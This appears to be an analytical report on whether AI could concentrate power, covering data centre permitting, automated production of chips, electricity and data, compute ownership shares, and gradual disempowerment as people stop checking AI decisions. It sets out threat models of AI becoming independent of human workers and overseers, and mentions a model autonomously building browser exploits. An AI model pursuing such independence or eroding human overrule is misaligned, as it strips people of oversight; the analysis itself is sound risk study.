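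These rules can protect households, but they are unlikely to deter a developer. Suppose a 300-megawatt data centre needs $300 million of new power lines. If a million households shared the cost, they would pay $300 each, whereas the data centre would pay $1 million per megawatt. OpenAI's site at Abilene cost about $38 million per megawatt, so the lines would add less than 3% to the cost of a similar project. Regulators who want to limit how much compute someone controls would therefore need to refuse permission, rather than just charge the full cost of the lines.

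### Would people resist in time?

People can see and hear a data centre, and its effects fall mostly on one neighbourhood, so neighbours have good reason to organise. They are much less likely to notice that a cloud company has let AI decide which customers get its chips. New York's study covers electricity, water, air and community health, and could be thorough on all of these without addressing who controls the computing inside data centres.

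Opponents also have the most leverage before construction. A planning board can delay a building for years, but it has little say over what the chips do once the building is running. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once AI systems did most of the work and staffed the army. Resistance therefore has to come early, when the danger is still hard to see. People might miss it because companies keep their most advanced work secret, or because events move faster than elections. Regulators can be slow too. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Ofgem, the British energy regulator, will probably not make a final decision on companies' new grid plans until 2028, while data centres crowd the queue for grid connections.

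Governments may also decide that they want more data centres, even if local residents object. In early December 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a permitting bill that *The New York Times* called the biggest rewrite of environmental laws in a generation, according to AIAIAI.FYI. President Trump said he would sign it. The bill would also make data centres pay more for electricity from the grid. If it becomes law, elected politicians will still control the input, but they will have used that control to help the industry build. A government that approved every project because it feared falling behind China would still have the legal power to refuse, but that power would not limit construction.

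Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that competition between countries will lead to reckless adoption. They argue that accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, which gives its government a reason to regulate. They point to nuclear power, where there was no arms race like the one in nuclear weapons, and where local fears led to a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. Data centres are similar in one respect, because the noise and higher electricity bills are local. But this argument is about how countries use AI, and many of the largest data centres are for developing models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the rhetoric of a race between the United States and China has focused on model development.

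They also acknowledge that the American government works badly. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they blame decades of accumulated procedures and stages at which someone can block a decision. They warn that this tempts presidents and governors to act alone, which can itself concentrate power. Hochul's order is a mild example, since she issued it in place of a bill that both houses had passed.

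Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to get better at ordinary lawmaking instead. But the procedures that slow governments down also slow the builders of data centres. Environmental review, for example, gave the Orangetown board a way to delay DataBank. A state that removed such procedures could respond to AI more quickly, but its citizens would have fewer ways to stop a data centre they did not want.

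## Can AI systems produce chips, electricity and data without people?

People have leverage over data centres because planning boards can refuse permission for them and because nobody can build or repair them without workers. Electricians wire the buildings, engineers service the lithography machines, and crews restore power lines after storms. If they all stopped work, whoever controlled the chips would have fewer working ones each year. Workers have this leverage only until AI systems and robots can do the same jobs.

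Some workers could stop a data centre much faster than others. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years. A strike at the chip factories would therefore stop compute from growing, but most of the existing chips would keep working for years. A strike that cut off the site's gas could shut it down within days.

Partial automation could weaken people's leverage long before the last job disappeared, by shrinking the workforce. If a fab needed 20 specialists instead of several thousand staff, each specialist could do great damage by leaving, but the owner could afford to pay all 20 lavishly and watch them closely.

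AI already helps make some of the chips, data and software used to build more AI. This cycle, called the production loop, would run without people only if AI systems and their robots could do every step.

### Three feedback loops and an industrial explosion

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops in AI progress. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and produces better data, which leads to more capable AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better equipment for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which increases the number of chips. The software loop is the fastest, because a better training method can run on existing hardware within weeks. A new chip design has to be manufactured first,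 and a new chip factory takes years to build.

Whether a loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the software research and take 12 months to double their own efficiency. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Davidson and colleagues describe their analysis as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

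To produce chips without people, robots would have to build not only chip factories but also power plants, mines and more robots. Forethought's researchers call rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin before robots are good enough to do the physical work, with AI directing human workers, and to speed up as robots take over.

Economists can estimate its speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables show how much machinery, steel and labour it takes to make more machinery, so an economist can set the cost of labour to zero and calculate how fast the machines could reproduce themselves. A guest on Forethought's podcast who wrote a series on the subject estimated that such an economy would double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

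Suppose robots run $100 billion worth of mines, factories and power plants around the clock. If, after repairs, these produce another $100 billion of the same equipment each year, the stock doubles annually and is 1,024 times as large after ten years. If they produce only $50 billion per $100 billion, the stock doubles every 1.7 years and grows about 58-fold in ten years. Real economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce and partly because the number of workers who can run new machines is limited.

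The estimate depends heavily on free labour, which assumes that robots can already do every physical job. It also assumes that nothing else limits growth. The podcast's guest argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that competition would make it difficult for anyone to choose slow growth. But input-output tables average across whole industries, so they can miss a single product with few makers that delays production of many others. If everything else could double each year but the supply of electrical transformers doubled only every four years, an economy that needed a fixed number of transformers per factory would grow less than sixfold in ten years. Engineers might find ways to use fewer. The guest expects cheap, disposable infrastructure to suit a fast-growing economy, and a transformer that only had to last five years might be much easier to make.

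### The software loop at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the software loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

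METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

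METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is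 clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, and they consist of well-specified tasks, so the results may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up software research, but the research it describes still involves people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

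Scarce compute may already be holding the software loop back. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She starts from a standard way of measuring AI progress:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gains from better software

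Suppose half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better software. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software accounted for two-thirds of past progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Software research itself takes both labour and compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of research depends on the square root of each:

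speed of research = √labour × √experiment compute

With no extra experiment compute, making research go three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra guesses that it now requires about ten times as much, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

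If Cotra is right, doing work ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress. She still thinks the gains could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution to research would have to keep growing fast enough to offset limited compute and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### How one slow step limits the whole

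In Cotra's formula, extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. Many physical projects allow less substitution. Concrete has to set before anyone can install a machine on it, however good the plans are. When steps have to happen in order, the slow ones come to take up most of the time as the others speed up.

If AI speeds up 90% of a project's duration tenfold, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before:

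overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.3

If AI speeds up only half of the project, the whole goes just 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does that share 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If a project depends on people or slow machinery for half of its duration, even infinitely capable AI can at most double the project's speed by speeding up the rest. Going faster requires speeding up the slow half or finding a way to do without it.

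The same problem makes it hard to interpret figures on AI-written code. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its products and systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the code was as good as before and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader reasoned that if researchers spend half their time on other work, and can use new code only as fast as that work allows, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means either that the other work is not such a strict limit, or that much of the extra code adds little to the research.

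### Chips

Chip design is mostly done on computers, so AI can speed it up without robots. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that in one test, an AI agent from the company Verkor turned a 219-word brief into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor would perform about as well as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Some people in the industry pointed out that the underlying models had probably been trained on similar open-source designs.

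That objection is weaker against the next version. For *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Krishna and colleagues gave the agent a method that Google had announced weeks earlier, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it generates text. As far as they knew, nobody had built hardware for it. In 80 hours the agent designed a circuit, found and fixed an error in its own arithmetic, and laid the design out for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. In the largest simulated test, a small language model handled only 64 words or word fragments at a time, because Verkor had too few servers to run a longer test.

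Nobody has manufactured the circuit. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck. They estimate that a set of masks, the stencils used to print a chip, costs more than $30 million for the most advanced process, and no software update can repair a faulty circuit, so engineers have good reason to be careful. A normal chip project takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million.

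The established suppliers of design software are adopting agents too. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell them but define "autonomous" differently, and that the agents still rely on the companies' older tools. OpenAI and Synopsys are also building a model to operate those tools, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

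OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is a useful test because it has gone into production. OpenAI says that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its models helped speed up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time at about 16 months, but they count from mid-2024, when OpenAI hired the first team members. That would put tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

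Design took about nine months, and manufacturing, testing and installation took roughly another year. If AI had sped up the design work by a further ten times, the whole project would have taken about 13 months instead of 21, making it only 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI also still needed the usual suppliers. TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip only runs models, so OpenAI has to train new ones on chips from Nvidia and others.

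Better designs can still ease a physical shortage. The method that Verkor's agent built into hardware shrinks one part of a model's memory use by a factor of 4.3. If that part took up 40% of a system's memory, the system would need about 31% less memory. Memory is the component in shortest supply, so this would be a substantial gain without a new factory.

Chip fabrication is already highly automated. In leading fabs, overhead vehicles carry wafers from one machine to the next, and few people work among the machines. But people still install and repair the equipment and work out why a batch of chips has failed. Each fab also depends on suppliers with their own specialists. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. If making chips involved 500 specialised jobs and robots could do 99% of them, production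 would still stop without people to do the other five.

To become independent of people, AI systems would not necessarily need the most advanced chips. Older manufacturing processes don't use extreme-ultraviolet light, and more companies know how to run them. The resulting chips would use far more electricity for the same calculations, which would make it harder to produce enough electricity without people.

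### Electricity

Generating electricity takes less specialized technology than making chips, but building new supply is slow. A developer can avoid the wait of about five years for an American grid connection by building its own gas plant, but it then has to wait for turbines. In 2025 large transformers typically took two to four years to arrive, and large gas turbines could take longer.

These waits can overlap, so shortening one of them may not let a power plant open any sooner. Suppose a developer orders a transformer that takes three years to arrive and, on the same day, a turbine that takes four. If AI helped the transformer factory deliver in one year, the plant would still have to wait four years for the turbine. If AI instead cut the wait for the turbine to two years, the plant could open one year earlier, because it would still need to wait three years for the transformer.

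AI could help most with the paperwork, including the studies grid operators must do of how each new plant or data centre would affect the rest of the network. Much of that work is calculation. If studies took up two years of the five-year wait and AI did them ten times faster, the wait would fall to 3.2 years. Building lines and substations, or waiting for other projects in the queue, might take up the other three years.

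Long waits for turbines partly reflect manufacturers' reluctance to build new factories, which could leave them with too much capacity if demand fell. If they became convinced that AI developers would keep buying, they could expand with today's technology and workers. Current waiting times are therefore better evidence about the next few years than about what robots could eventually build.

Solar power with batteries is probably easier to automate than gas power. Factories mass-produce the panels and batteries, the panels have few moving parts, and building a solar farm involves repeating the same simple job thousands of times. Construction companies already use robots to put panels in place. A site with enough panels and batteries would need neither a turbine nor a grid connection, though it would need a lot of land. People would still have to make the electronics, prepare the ground and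 repair storm damage until robots could do these jobs.

Maintenance is harder for robots than construction in one respect, because faults are irregular, while a task like fitting identical panels can be practised. A crew might have to find a damaged cable under a flooded road, or replace a pump in a space that wasn't designed for robots. AI that runs an existing power station well may still be unable to do this work.

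### Data

Data is the easiest of the three inputs to produce without people, at least where a computer can check the answers. An AI system can write thousands of programming problems, try to solve them and learn from the solutions that pass the tests. No person has to read any of them. In the Verkor project, the agent checked one arithmetic circuit against 918,000 test cases it generated itself, using an existing software library to supply the right answers.

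AI systems would find it harder to produce data without people when the data has to come from physical experiments. A simulation can predict how a new chip manufacturing process will behave, but engineers find out how many chips work by making some. A wafer spends about three months in a leading fab, so an AI system that needed the results of one batch before planning the next would get about four rounds of results a year, however fast it ran. It could test many variations in each batch, and better simulations could reduce the number of rounds, but people or machines would still have to run the fab and measure the chips.

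Much of the evidence about physical production is private. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that data and reusable designs are the main barriers to entry in AI chip design, because most real designs stay inside chip companies. Some start-ups sell AI developers training tasks built from engineers' feedback, with tools and automatic scoring. Others work inside a customer's design process and learn from its engineers. Both kinds still depend on people who have built chips, though that dependence might shrink if a model learned enough from them.

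Robots also need physical data, such as how cables bend, how tightly to turn a bolt and what a worn bearing sounds like. Simulations can provide some of this, and working robots would collect more. The first robots would be slow and make mistakes, but other robots would learn from the data collected during each repair, which could become its own feedback loop.

People would remain the only source of some data, such as what they want from a product or whether a treatment has relieved their pain. This would give them leverage only over AI systems that are trying to serve them. An economy of automated firms that mainly supplied one another would have little use for such data.

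### What would settle the question

A chip plant that ran for several years with almost no human labour would be strong evidence that AI systems could do without people. Observers would have to count the human work in repairs, spare parts and materials, since a factory with ten employees might still depend on thousands of people at its suppliers. A power station that robots built and maintained would be an easier test, and solar farms will probably pass it first.

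Some signs should appear earlier. Companies could report how many hours of human work, including contractors' work, go into each megawatt of new capacity or each thousand wafers. If those hours fell by 90% while output grew, people's leverage would be shrinking even if no factory was fully automated. Other signs would be robots making most of the parts for new robots, including the motors and chips, or the wait for a turbine falling from years to months.

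Software research could keep accelerating for several years while fabs, turbines and power lines took as long to build as they do now. AI systems would then be far more capable than today's but would still depend on human workers, such as electricians.

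## Does an early lead in the inputs grow or fade?

An early lead in an input such as compute grows if the leader's share of the total rises and fades if that share falls, even if everyone has more. If data centres continue to need human workers, the companies and countries with the most compute can usually afford to hire the most of them. They could use their profits to build more data centres, use those to develop better AI, and extend their lead. Alternatively, competitors could copy them and catch up.

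### Who holds compute now

Compute is the easiest of the three inputs to measure. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of around five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

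Epoch also tracks which countries the chips go to. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. It also has three of the 60 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). The estimates of ownership and location use different methods and cover different periods, so the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean that China is catching up.

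The companies that own the most compute don't necessarily build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, runs the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see.

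### Checking three common figures

Stead and Hobbs write that Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. The first two figures are reasonable if readers know what they measure, but the third looks too high.

Nvidia's share of spending overstates its share of compute because its chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values at what Google pays its supplier. Suppose a customer pays Nvidia $30,000 for a chip and Google pays its supplier $10,000 for an equally powerful one. Nvidia would receive 75% of the spending but supply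 only half of the compute. Epoch estimates that TPUs alone supplied about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce Nvidia's share further.

Comparisons with earlier years can also mislead. Epoch's sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so Nvidia's share in the early data looks higher than it was.

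The TSMC figure is more reliable, although the exact share depends on which chips count as "most advanced". TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts TSMC's share at more than 90%. Epoch can use customs records to track where AI chips go because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan. But TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and many of their competitors, so its control of this choke point doesn't give any one AI developer a lead.

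Epoch estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together own about 55% of AI compute. The share owned by all five large American owners is closer to two-thirds. A two-thirds figure for the three alone may describe the market for renting computing, since they are the largest cloud companies, rather than ownership of AI chips.

### How one actor could outgrow the world

A country or company could dominate the world economy just by growing faster than everyone else for long enough, without taking anything from anyone. Stead and Hobbs's list of ways that AI could disempower most people includes one country's economy far outgrowing the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that explosive growth could concentrate power enough to make a global government more likely.

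The calculation is simplest with odds. An actor with a share *s* of the world economy has odds of s ÷ (1 − s), so a share of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. If the actor grows at a rate *g* each year and everyone else grows at *h*:

next year's odds = this year's odds × (1 + g) ÷ (1 + h)

If one actor's economy grows by 30% a year and the rest of the world's grows by 3%, the ratio between them rises by 26% a year in the actor's favor. An actor that starts with 10% of the world economy reaches 90% in about 19 years and 99% in about 29. A country that starts with a quarter, roughly the largest share any country has today, reaches 90% in about 14 years.

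| Years from the start | Leader's share if others grow 3% a year | If others grow 20% a year | If others match the leader after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 26% | 14% | 26% |
| 10 | 53% | 20% | 26% |
| 20 | 92% | 36% | 26% |
| 30 | 99% | 55% | 26% |

The leader's share depends much more on the gap in growth rates than on how fast the leader itself grows. If everyone else matches the leader's 30% growth after five years, the leader's share stops rising at about 26%, even though its economy is growing as fast as before.

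Everyone else could still get richer while their share shrinks. In the 19 years the leader takes to go from 10% to 90%, the rest of the world's economy grows by about 75%. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

The leader would also have to grow to about 146 times its starting size in those 19 years, making it more than 14 times as large as the whole world economy was at the start. Growth like that probably requires robots that can build factories and power plants with very little human labour. A leader that was ahead only in software would run short of chips and electricity long before then.

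Even with such robots, the leader would have to stay ahead of everyone else. Other countries could grow faster by buying its robots, investing in its companies or copying its methods. Britain industrialised first, but by the First World War the United States and Germany had overtaken it in manufacturing. Copying took them decades, which would be too slow to catch a leader whose economy doubled every few years.

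A leader could also try to keep its lead by refusing to sell its best technology. Some governments already aim to protect or extend a lead in compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. But a country that refuses to sell loses income and encourages its customers to make their own technology. When the United States tightened its controls and Nvidia's official exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least as measured by the chips' rated performance.

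The same formula can describe compute. The five large American owners' odds, meaning their share divided by everyone else's, rose from 1.70 in early 2024 to 2.45 at the end of 2025, or about 23% a year. At that pace they would own 90% of the world's AI compute by early 2032. However, the five compete with one another, so their combined share could rise even as the leading company lost its place.

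### A lead in chips has to be renewed

Total compute grows so quickly that existing chips soon make up only a small share of it. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, a company that owned 25% of it and bought nothing more would own 10% after one year and 4% after two.

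A lead depends mostly on who gets the new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs with as much compute as 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That is about half the compute of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025, though some of the new ones may be for others, since Google has begun to sell them. A newcomer with enough money could overtake an established owner in a couple of years, but only if it could get a place in the queue for memory and packaging.

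Individual companies have struggled to stay in front. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, and Epoch AI reports that sites built for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all held the record. Anthropic now uses xAI's record-breaking site, Colossus 1, even though the two companies' models compete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI's compounding advantages "systematically eliminate competition over time". The rising share held by the five largest owners fits the claim that advantages compound, but so far those owners still face plenty of competition from one another.

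Leaders can invest more than their competitors because they earn more, but even the richest are approaching the limit of what their income can fund. The five companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To keep increasing investment faster than income, they have to borrow, issue shares or spend their savings.

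AI developers that rent their compute are increasing their spending on it even faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch researcher Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's equivalent spending is tripling each year.

Even when a company's compute grows this fast, its share of the total rises slowly if everyone else's compute is growing quickly too. If OpenAI started with 12.5% of the world's compute, and its compute tripled each year while everyone else's grew 2.5-fold, it would have about 20% after three years. It would take almost 11 years to reach half, and by then it would need more than 100,000 times as much compute as it started with. Shortages of electricity, chips or money would almost certainly slow its growth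 before then, and its final share would depend on whether they slowed its competitors more than they slowed OpenAI.

A financial crash could make the largest companies more dominant even as the industry shrank. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that, unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust like the one after the railway boom. A company with other sources of income, such as search advertising, could buy a bankrupt developer's data centres for far less than they cost to build. Antitrust authorities could block those purchases or make the buyer give competitors access, but they would have to act while the sellers urgently needed money.

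High prices help newcomers in the meantime. Nvidia's margin gives its customers a strong reason to design their own chips, as Google, Amazon and OpenAI have done. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that suppliers further up the chain are also investing more because graphics chips and memory are scarce, and that AI developers are starting to act like the large cloud companies. This creates more owners, but it could also eventually let a successful developer control both the models and the data centres they run on.

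### How much usage data helps the leader

A company with more users collects more usage data, which it can use to improve its product and attract more users. In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues expect this feedback loop to help dominant firms build better AI agents than smaller competitors can.

How far the lead grows depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. Suppose an agent's error rate falls by a tenth each time its developer's data doubles. A company with eight times as much data as a competitor has had three more doublings, so its agent makes 27% fewer errors. If the competitor's agent fails at 10% of tasks, the leader's fails at 7.3%. The leader needs sixteen times as much data as its competitor to cut its error rate by another 10%. If both companies double their data every year, the relative gap stays the same. It widens only if enough customers notice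 the difference and switch.

Customers are more likely to notice the benefit of a leader's extra data in specialised work. A company that handles most insurance claims will see rare kinds of fraud that a smaller one may never see, and records of that fraud may be hard to buy or simulate. For general tasks such as writing code, competitors can produce practice problems with answers that a computer can check. They can also train their models on the leading model's answers, so part of what the leader learned from its users passes to them. A leader can try to prevent this by restricting access to its model, but then it has fewer customers and collects less data.

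### More agents and better agents

Whoever holds compute can use it to run AI agents, and people could differ enormously in the agents they have. Sharp and colleagues call this agentic inequality. They distinguish between whether someone has an agent at all, how good each agent is, and how many they can use at once. These differences compound because a large organisation may have both more agents and better ones.

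Small differences in quality matter more on long tasks than on short ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so only 8% of the time. On a three-step task, the success rates are 97% and 86%, so the less accurate agent might be good enough if it is cheaper.

Falling prices should give more people access to capable agents. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that costs $90 today would cost $10 next year and just over $1 the year after. A small business could then afford work that only a large company can pay for now.

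But a price cut doesn't reduce the gap in the number of agents, because a company that spends a thousand times as much as another can run a thousand times as many agents at any price. How much the extra agents help depends on the task. A household checking its electricity contract needs one competent agent, and the thousandth would add almost nothing. In a contest, such as a negotiation, a lawsuit or a cyberattack, the result also depends on the other side's agents. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a more sophisticated corporate agent consistently got better deals from a weaker agent acting for a consumer. If every consumer had an equally good agent, this advantage could disappear, and companies would find it harder to hide bad terms.

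There is also some evidence of levelling in the labour market. In several studies of individual firms, AI tools helped less experienced workers most. Sharp and colleagues say this may not continue once agents do whole jobs by themselves, because the gains might then go to whoever owns the agents.

Ownership figures may also understate the largest owners' advantage in running agents. Newer chips have improved at this work faster than their basic calculating speed suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. A country that depends on older or weaker chips could have a smaller share of the world's agents than of its compute. Agents also need access to other companies' software, databases and payment systems, and those companies could refuse it however many chips the agents'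 owner had.

### The gap between open and closed models

Leads in AI models have been much shorter than leads in compute. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer or a partner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed model, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

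Models that are a few months behind can still do important work. In a test by Epoch, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues report that it did this without human help, working from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received.

Chinese developers came within three months of the best public models even though China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. This is good evidence that a large lead in compute does not automatically become a large lead in models, although Chinese developers may have had more than a tenth to work with, because they can rent computing abroad.

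Still, the difference in ability can grow even if the gap stays at three months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to. If so, three months brings as much progress as six months did before. The comparison also covers only public models. A developer that kept its best model for internal research could extend its lead while the public gap stayed the same, and its competitors would have nothing new to copy. 80,000 Hours considers it fairly likely that feedback loops in AI development will give some actors a big lead.

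The gap is a weaker guide to hardware because copying a model is nearly free, while copying a data centre costs as much as building one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets all the knowledge in it within hours, but still needs chips and electricity to run it. If the United States and China ran the same model on all the AI compute each has received since 2022, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. Better software would let both countries run more copies without changing that ratio. To change it, China would have to get a larger share of new chips. Making those chips requires lithography machines, which competitors cannot copy the way they can copy a model.

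### What measurements would tell the two cases apart

The five large American owners' share of the world's AI compute is the simplest figure to follow. If the ratio of their compute to everyone else's keeps rising by 23% a year, their share will be about 79% at the end of 2027. If it is still near 71% then, or has fallen, new owners are keeping up. Google's share matters more for the risk that one company will dominate. A rise in Google's share from a quarter to a third would be more worrying than a gain of a few percentage points for the group.

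It would also help to know what share of their compute the owners rent out. At present they rent a lot of it to developers whose models compete with their own. If they began to refuse profitable customers so they could use the chips themselves, they would probably have decided that a lead in AI was worth more than the rent. Nvidia's profit margin would show whether new chip designers were having an effect. Chips designed by Nvidia's own customers should push the margin down, so if it stayed high for years after those chips arrived, that would suggest Nvidia still had few real competitors.

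Researchers could measure a lead in AI models by ability as well as by months, and include unreleased models. Outside evaluators such as METR have already examined one company's internal models. Repeating this at several companies would show whether the gap between internal and public models is growing.

The clearest evidence that one country's economy is outgrowing the rest would be a lasting gap in growth rates. A few years of faster growth could just mean that the country adopted AI first. If it still grew much faster after other countries had the same models, a shortage of something harder to copy, most likely chips, electricity or robots, would be holding them back.

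## Does running the inputs for people turn into controlling them?

Companies that own data centres and power lines already leave many routine decisions about them to software, but keep the right to overrule it or switch it off. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on that right becoming useless in practice, because people stop checking the software's decisions and eventually forget how to make those decisions themselves.

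### From advice to dependence

Delegation usually begins with an AI system recommending actions and a person deciding whether to take them. If the recommendations are nearly always good, the person starts to approve them by habit. Approval then looks like a pointless delay, so the organisation drops it. After some years the people who used to make the decisions have left or lost practice, and the organisation can no longer easily do without the system.

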